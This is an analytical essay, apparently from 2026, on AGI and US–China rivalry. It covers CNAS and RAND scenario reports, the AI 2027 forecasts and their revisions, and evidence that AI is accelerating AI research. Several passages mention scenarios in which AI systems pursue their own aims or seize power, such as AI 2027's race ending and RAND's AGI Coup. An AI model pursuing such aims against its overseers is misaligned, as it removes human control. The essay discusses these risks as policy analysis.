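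Armed forces would have to trust an AGI before they could make much use of it. CNAS (2026) argued in March that AI's limited abilities had so far been the main constraint on its military use, and that trust would be the next one. Commanders who suspect that an adversary has tampered with the system, or that it is misaligned, will want people to check its work, which makes the AGI slower and more expensive to use.

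Loss of control fits awkwardly in this list because in the other cases a government uses AGI for its own purposes. Treating it as an influence on the US–China balance makes sense for an accident that cripples one country and spares the other, but much less sense for RAND's AGI Coup or the race ending of *AI 2027*, where neither government has any power left. CNAS covers the extreme case separately in *Sovereign Agents*, a report on the path to irreversible loss of control.

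The political effects include damage to social cohesion, which Stokes wants governments to soften. A country could lead in AI and still lose influence if its citizens turned against the changes. Social disruption also weakens the United States in RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario.

### When building AGI would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Both could be right, since Stokes is writing about AGI rather than superintelligence. But if superintelligence follows AGI within months, as it does in *AI 2027*, a government would have barely begun to use AGI before it had something far stronger. Stokes's claim would still be true of AGI, but it would no longer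 give the country that was behind much reassurance.

The claim could fail if AGI produced a weapon that worked without being widely adopted. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", made possible by an AI that is extremely good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences. A small team could launch such a strike without retraining an army. But the victim might have disconnected its most important systems, as China does in *AI 2027*, and might still have nuclear weapons.

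A more serious possibility is that the AGI could do the converting itself. Stokes describes a state applying AGI to one valuable task after another. But RAND's self-copying agents could plan factories, negotiate with suppliers and run production lines themselves, much as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. Firms and armies have adopted AI slowly so far, but this is good evidence for Stokes only while humans have to do the adopting.

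An AGI like that would raise the question of who controlled it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies to the claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States will still control it. This is a strong point in Stokes's favour, because the AGI that needs the least human help to produce power is probably also the hardest for a government to control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the conversion of AI into power goes extremely well, but the AIs end up holding that power.

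An early lead could also become permanent more slowly. Researchers at RAND use the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead, in which a country deploys capable AI widely, reinvests the proceeds and pulls further ahead until its rivals can hardly catch up. Because deployment is part of this loop, the concept supports Stokes's view that inventing AGI isn't enough. But it also means that the first country to convert AGI into economic strength could become dominant, even if another country built AGI first.

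The advantage of building AGI first depends on how long a country takes to turn AGI into dominance. Suppose the United States builds AGI six months before China but needs three years to spread it through its industry and armed forces. China would have AGI for two and a half of those years, so being first might gain the United States very little. If the same process took two months, the lead could be decisive. *Winning Arms Races*, on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, asks advocates of a race what they would do after winning. To keep its lead for more than a year or two, the winner would have to stop other countries from getting AGI, because they would know it was possible and could copy or steal it.

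### Four phases and the case for sabotage

Stokes divides the rivalry into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. RAND's Two Moonshots, Mushroom Cloud Computing, The New '90s and Cold War 2 match these phases in roughly that order. RAND presents its scenarios as alternatives, whereas in Stokes's scheme a single rivalry can pass through all four phases. This is an advantage because it shows that a government's success in one phase can create the danger it faces in the next.

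The reasons for using force also change with the phase. While a rival is on the cusp of AGI, an attack might stop it from developing the technology. Once the rival has AGI, the attacker has to find every copy and may face defences that AGI helped to build. A government that believes the first country to get AGI will gain a large advantage therefore has the strongest reason to attack before it can be sure that its rival is about to develop it.

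Stokes discusses how the "laggard state", the country that is behind, might sabotage the leader. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on physical infiltration and on cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also considers bombing Chinese data centres, including before China has AGI. According to the French technology site Developpez.com, he calls this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

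Stokes concedes that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe it. This seems likely, since people disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI even though they could use it, and a secret model would be much harder to judge. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that China would have to steal Anthropic's Mythos to find out what it could do, because Anthropic had not made it available for testing. American officials would have the same problem with a secret Chinese model. They might have to decide whether to attack without knowing which phase they were in.

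### Talking to China and preparing to steal from it

Stokes makes nine recommendations. Washington should balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI developers, and limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure. It should offer other countries forms of AGI compatible with democracy, without needlessly restricting their choices, and set up programmes to soften AGI's effects on society. It should also develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. The players in Two Moonshots asked for similar technical expertise.

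The other three recommendations concern China most directly. Stokes wants the US to discuss AGI with allies and with China through diplomatic channels, run the scenario exercise on intervening to stop a Chinese AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Although loss of control is one of his five mechanisms, none of the nine recommendations is directly about making AI systems safer. The talks and the tracking system come closest.

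Theft could undermine diplomacy, because Beijing might walk out of the talks if it caught American spies inside an AGI laboratory. Even before that, it could suspect American negotiators of gathering intelligence. But states have often spied on each other while negotiating. The United States and the Soviet Union did so throughout their arms-control talks, and spy satellites helped each side check that the other was complying. Stokes thinks policymakers should expect constant tension between rivalry and coordination, and should manage it instead of choosing "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation".

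The talks he has in mind are modest. In an article summarised in *Sharper*, he and Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, propose that the two countries agree on measures to prevent accidents with military AI, without unrealistic limits on innovation. The leaders of both countries had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. An accident-prevention agreement could probably survive a spying scandal. The deal in *AI 2040* would be far more vulnerable to one because each country would have to let the other inspect its data centres, although published research would leave less to steal.

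Stealing AGI would be harder than stealing a file. Lohn writes that a thief might want the model weights, the algorithms, the tacit knowledge needed for training, and the chips. The weights might be enough to run a model, but improving it could require know-how that exists mainly in its developers' heads. Stokes acknowledges that it has been decades since US intelligence agencies were organised to collect technological secrets. Theft also wouldn't fix misalignment. If China's AGI were pursuing aims of its own, the United States would acquire a copy with the same problem, perhaps without the records that would help researchers notice it.

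Stokes's argument about converting AGI into power supports preparing for theft much better than preparing for air strikes. If China needed years to turn AGI into power, the United States would have time to copy the technology or build its own, and starting a war because China got there first would be reckless. Strikes make more sense if AGI brings power almost at once, which Stokes argues against. He could reply that nobody will know in advance which kind of AGI is coming, and that an exercise is an inexpensive way to find out when intervention would be a mistake.

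Much of the press coverage left out that purpose. Shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington, China.com (2026), a Chinese news portal, said that an American think tank was proposing military strikes on Chinese data centres. Its headline called the idea extremely reckless. A private exercise might teach American officials something useful, but publicly recommending one also gives China a reason to hide its data centres or protect them better.

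### The CNAS report on the five questions

*Superpowers and AGI* gives no date for AGI. Stokes expects the push towards it to shape US–China competition over "the coming years and decades", so he allows for much slower change than *AI 2027*, where the contest ends within a few years. He does not quantify the speed of AI research, and thinks change depends mainly on how quickly each state can put AGI to use.

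He stresses two dangers most, a lasting shift of power to China and a war between the two countries. Misaligned AI could add to either danger but is not central to his analysis, in which governments make nearly all the important decisions. He treats AGI as something they own, use, sabotage or steal, except where humans lose control of it.

Stokes's recommendations point to a world in which the United States stays competitive, other countries can choose AI that is compatible with democracy, and the rivalry continues without war. He doesn't describe a final settlement or expect either country to win outright.

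## When AGI arrives, and how the dates have held up

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AGI will arrive and revises its dates every few months. CNAS and RAND mostly assume AGI for the sake of argument and leave the date open. Negele, Juijn and colleagues come closer to a forecast in RAND's December 2025 report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. They consider it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

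| Source | Date of AGI | Forecast or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the story | July 2027, when OpenBrain announces it | The year its authors thought most likely |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2025 | 2028 | Forecast |
| Lifland's median, April 2025 | 2031 | Forecast |
| Kokotajlo's median, January 2026 | End of 2030 | Forecast |
| Lifland's median, January 2026 | Start of 2035 | Forecast |
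| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |
| *AI 2040* | Mid-2030s | Result of an assumed treaty |
| RAND's eight futures | None | Assumption that AGI is possible |
| RAND's Day After exercises | Crisis usually 12 to 18 months after the game | Assumption that keeps the world familiar to players |
| RAND's report on Europe | 2030 to 2040, or earlier | Loose forecast without a probability |
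| CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* | None | Assumption that AGI is imminent or already here |

The range in RAND's report on Europe is so loose that events could hardly prove it wrong. AGI in either 2028 or 2039 would fit it. Negele and colleagues also use RAND Europe's broader definition of AGI, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts are about AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The two groups could therefore expect the same events and still give different years for AGI.

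### From 2027 to the 2030s

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI would still have a lot to learn after it topped the benchmarks. Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and "would be annoying to change".

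A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be well before their median year. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, gives 2028 15 per cent and spreads the rest thinly over the following decades. Their most likely year is 2027, but they think AGI will probably arrive after 2028.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI dates later during 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Kokotajlo's median reached the end of 2029 in August and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model and an experiment found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. A new forecasting model, published on 31 December, supported his later move to 2035.

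Newspapers including the *Guardian* reported these changes as a retreat from 2027. The AI Futures Project objected that they had compared the year it previously considered most likely with its new medians. Some had mistaken the default settings on its website, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years. The team is right about the statistics, though it concedes that it had not reported its medians very prominently.

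The new model focuses on the automated coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's code could still fall short if the company needed its engineers to decide what to build and catch mistakes. The milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder in late 2029 and Lifland expected it in early 2032.

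### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what had happened. For each prediction, they calculated how fast reality had moved relative to the scenario. Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s predictions varied. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario predicted that a company would reach that figure in June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of the year, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. The non-numerical predictions mostly held up, though the leading American companies were within about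 two months of each other rather than the predicted three to nine.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred the lower figure because they are much more certain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI can do with a given amount of it.

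A critic writing for Second Thoughts thought even 65 per cent was too generous. AI's acceleration of research, on which the scenario depends, had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction pulled the average up. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But revenue shows that customers find AI useful, not that it speeds up AI research.

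The AI Futures Project turns the pace into dates by taking the time from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to each milestone and dividing it by 0.65. *AI 2027* has coding automated around the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 2.7 years, or late 2027. Superintelligence, which comes 2.75 years after publication in the race ending, moves to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for this, it put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

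### METR's task-length trend

The team's later revisions draw heavily on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then found each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself needs.

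METR first found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, or roughly tripling each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, and the time horizon of the best public models at 27 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already reported the tenfold rate but predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

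Even people who follow the trend closely have had trouble predicting it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's 27 hours is close to her guess, but METR had by then switched to harder tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The measurement is also noisy, since the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

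Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI does worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027* the ratio is over 100.

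If that gap stayed the same size, it would only delay AGI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem for the forecasters, because benchmark results would become less and less useful for predicting performance in real research.

### Back towards 2027

The team's dates moved closer again in April. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a personal judgement that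 METR's data could not have settled.

By August the team had two more ways to forecast the automated coder, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to one. The first extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The second, which the AI Futures Project prefers, uses how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

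All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But he chose the inputs for each, and the team concedes that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. A reader also objected that a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster might still produce nothing without them. The speed-up is therefore evidence of an automated coder only if AI gets better at working alone as it gets better at helping programmers.

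At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, near the low end of the team's August estimate, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The team has now clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the dates easier to interpret but harder to score, because a slowdown by governments or companies could delay the predicted advances past 2028 without proving the forecast wrong.

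The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

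Much of the new forecast depends on the estimate that overall acceleration is 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations, most of which do not use the 1.7 figure, still put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the new dates would probably survive a somewhat lower estimate. But in August even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November. There is good reason to believe that AGI may be close, but forecasts of a particular month are much less reliable.

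### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

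Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

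This apparent error is large enough that readers of RAND's eight futures should be wary of the 2047 date Pavel and colleagues mention, which comes from a similar survey. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

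For 2025 alone, however, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters overestimated progress on benchmarks and had little reason, as a group, to change their views. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so underestimating AI's test performance did not always mean underestimating its economic effects.

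Contributors to *AI 2027* also disagreed about timelines. FutureSearch (2025), whose forecasters helped with the timelines supplement, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project did. It still held that view six months after publication, when the project was also moving its own dates later.

### The case for giving a date, and the case against

A scenario that gives no date for AGI doesn't become outdated if AGI arrives later than expected. RAND's eight futures are as useful now as they were in July 2025, and Stokes's four phases would still apply if AGI took until 2045. People who disagree about the date can also use them together. But undated scenarios give officials with other urgent problems no reason to start preparing this year. Those officials can't tell whether RAND's warning about a rapid takeoff applies to them or to their successors.

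Even a loose date for AGI can guide preparation. Negele and colleagues give a wide range and argue that, because the time left may be short, the European Commission should commission a report on preparing for AGI and receive it within about six months.

Precise dates make a scenario more useful because forecasters can find out where they went wrong. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project could see that its scenario was roughly right about American companies automating their coding in early 2026 but wrong about China, which had apparently not merged its AI projects. RAND cannot check Cold War 2 this way because it gave no dates for the events.

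People often overlook the probabilities attached to a forecast year. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2030, some newspapers treated it as a failed prediction, although he had never been confident about 2027. The team has sometimes added to this confusion. It headlined its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although at least one author gave AGI only a 35 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

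Signposts can create some urgency without a predicted year. One that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks. Three working weeks is 120 hours, a little over two doublings from METR's figure of 27 hours. If the trend continues, AI will reach 120 hours in about eight months, in the summer of 2027. The signpost may come later, because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and AI would still fail half of them at that length. But a government that had adopted the signpost would already have a reason to review its plans.

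## How fast AGI changes the world: research feedback against slow adoption

The two groups would disagree about the year after AGI arrives even if they agreed on when it will arrive. In *AI 2027*, AI that improves AI research brings superintelligence nine months after the superhuman coder. In most national-security scenarios, AGI changes little until firms, government agencies and armies put it to use. Stokes's argument about turning AGI into power is also based on this idea.

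In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes what happens if research and adoption are both slow. AI gets a little smarter and automates a little more of the economy, including the factories that make chips. The extra chips make AI a little smarter, and the process repeats over decades. *AI 2027* avoids this loop by having AI improve inside data centres before the rest of the economy has changed much.

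### Research feedback and the progress multiplier

*AI 2027* uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning better designs and training methods that get more out of the same chips. The multiplier excludes growth in the number of chips.

| Date in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain's best AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
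| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 |

AI overall improves more slowly than these multipliers suggest, because algorithms have accounted for only about half of its improvement since 2020. Alexander estimates that if algorithmic progress were ten times as fast and the supply of chips stayed the same, AI would improve about five times as fast.

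Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so feedback leads to an explosion only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that one generation of AI takes six months to build and each later generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The second takes four months, the third less than three, and the total never exceeds 18 months, however many generations follow. If the growing difficulty exactly cancels AI's growing help, every generation takes six months and progress never accelerates.

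### How much of the research stays slow

AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI makes 90 per cent of research work go fifty times as fast and does nothing for the other 10 per cent. In a project that used to take 100 days, 90 days of work shrink to 1.8, but the other 10 days of work still take 10 days. The project now takes 11.8 days, so it goes about 8.5 times as fast overall.

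| Share of work AI does not speed up | Overall speed-up if the rest goes 50 times as fast | Overall speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 | 100 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |

On this arithmetic, a multiplier of 50 is possible only if less than 2 per cent of the work stays slow.

Experiments are the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and smarter researchers do not make the chips run faster. Alexander concedes that this objection is partly right, but answers that intelligence can help in many small ways even with a fixed supply of chips, such as having the same researchers think faster. The *AI 2027* team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with plenty of AI help and no extra computing power. Most said somewhat faster, which is far less than fifty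 times. The scenario still reaches superintelligence in about a year because the team assumes that these small gains compound.

Assuming a fixed slow share may be too pessimistic, though, because thinking can partly replace experiments. A team with more time to think can choose its experiments better, run smaller ones and catch errors before they waste a week of computing. Economists often model this trade-off with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output depends on each input raised to some power. If research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour. Fifty times the labour then makes research about seven times as fast, close to the 8.5 in the first example.

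If a fixed 10 per cent of research stays slow, research can never go more than ten times as fast. The Cobb-Douglas model has no such limit, and 2,500 times the labour would make research fifty times as fast. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which model is more accurate when AI labour is extremely plentiful.

National-security authors seldom estimate how much of AI research will stay slow, and are more interested in the slow work of adoption that follows it. For OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national-security leaders, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, sees most of the job as work that AI does not speed up, and compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

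### Evidence from inside the AI companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most detailed evidence on research feedback, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

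METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The scores of Anthropic's models on it rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

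Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The company's unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. The speed-up surprised some well-informed people, including AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

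By its own subjective estimate, METR thinks AI probably accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

A twelvefold gain in people's work is compatible with a twofold gain in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate, although she did not take part in the assessment:

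1. AI gets better through both better software and more computing power for training. If only software progress accelerates, it has to more than double for progress overall to double. For example, if software and computing power had contributed equally before, software progress would have to triple. Cotra settles on two to three times as fast.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, so between four and nine times.
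3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need even more help to keep up the new pace, perhaps about ten times their original speed.

Cotra's tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. That helps more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would get in each other's way.

Her estimate that software progress is two to three times as fast is the one to compare with *AI 2027*'s multiplier, since both leave out growth in computing power. It is close to the multiplier of 3 that *AI 2027* gives Agent-2 in January 2027, but it is little help in judging whether multipliers of 25 or 50 are possible. If staff really work 12 times as fast and software progress has risen 2.5 times, the fixed-share model implies that about a third of the work has not sped up and that the multiplier cannot go much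 above 3. Cobb-Douglas fits the same figures reasonably well and has no such limit. A multiplier of 5 or 6 in 2027 would therefore be much stronger evidence for *AI 2027*'s account than anything measured so far. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

METR's explanation of the acceleration is also disputed. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power used for experiments. A company has a strong reason to buy more chips for its researchers when they can suddenly test more ideas. After accounting for this extra computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

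Tadepalli uses a model in which labour counts for slightly more than experiments (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45), so quadrupling labour makes software progress about 2.1 times as fast. If a company also doubles its computing power for experiments, the speedup rises to about 2.9 times. Part of the gain from the extra chips is still due to AI, because AI made them worth buying. But a company cannot copy chips as it copies software, so the more the acceleration depends on chips, the harder it will be to sustain. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports limits on computing power for research, such as the 20 per cent cap that Kokotajlo suggests.

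OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives more direct measurements of what the company's agents can do. In October 2026, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their performance was very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reported that they succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

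An agent's average success rate can obscure how much work people still have to do. If an agent reliably does half of a project's tasks and cannot do the other half, people still have to do that half, and the project goes at most twice as fast. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

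Google DeepMind has reported the weakest effect. In October, it said that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

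The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because if research is getting harder, a company may need a lot of AI help just to stay on its old trend. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, since each release can be a smaller step. The October measurements are better evidence about acceleration than a remark in an interview.

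### Evidence on adoption

Adoption should be easiest in software, because programmers took up AI early and their work is already digital. Even there, much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

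If coding goes 2.8 times as fast but releases come out only 1.3 times as fast, about two-thirds of the work between an idea and a release has not sped up. This estimate is rough, because the coding figure is the top of the range (a 180 per cent increase) and some of the extra code may be worthless. Even so, the share is much larger than the *AI 2027* scenario allows for inside OpenBrain.

Some of the remaining work is deciding what to build. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a company can produce much more code without speeding up its research by the same amount. Someone discussing his post gave product development as an example: when code is easier to produce, people can test more ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

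AI's effect is even harder to see in national statistics. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. The economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

These figures are good evidence that adoption has been slow, but weaker evidence that it will stay slow. Pruet and colleagues compare AI to electricity, which factories at first used to directly replace their central source of mechanical power. They suggest that people may not yet have found the right way to use AI either. By their rough estimate, the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written, yet this capacity has not changed the foundations of national power.

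Armed forces have further reasons to be slow, because their equipment takes many years to build and stays in service for decades. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. Ten years later, the science has advanced as much as it otherwise would have in a century. By then, the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines has not yet been deployed, but the science is already fifty years beyond what planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life. These submarines carry nuclear weapons and deter an attack only if an enemy cannot find them.

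The example shows that rapid research could make slow procurement dangerous. But a rival would also have to build the new sensors, install them across an ocean and train people to use them. The submarines would be in danger only if the rival did all this faster than the US Navy could respond, so the example also depends on the speed of adoption.

AI might shorten procurement, though probably by much less than it shortens research. Suppose a weapon takes ten years, with four years for design and six for approval, construction, testing and training. If AI made design fifty times as fast, the total would fall to just over six years. To save much more, governments would have to change their rules or let AI do more of the testing and approval. Pruet and colleagues' interviews suggest that whether they do so depends partly on what leaders believe about AI. One expert told them that leaders have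 enough information about AI but do not yet believe it at a gut level.

### Fast laboratories in a slow world

AI can speed up its own research while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. An AI company can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready, and a computer can check the results of much of their work. But a hospital or an army has to train staff, satisfy regulators and answer for mistakes. In late 2026, Anthropic was probably progressing twice as fast as before, while US productivity grew at an ordinary rate. *AI 2027* takes this pattern much further. Alexander describes its world just after the intelligence explosion as having a data centre full of superintelligences and everything else unchanged.

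Research and adoption compete for chips because a company can use its computing power either to improve its models or to serve customers. Alexander expects companies in the middle of an intelligence explosion to choose research and release few new models. The public might then see little change in the year when AI was improving fastest, and governments would get no warning from productivity figures.

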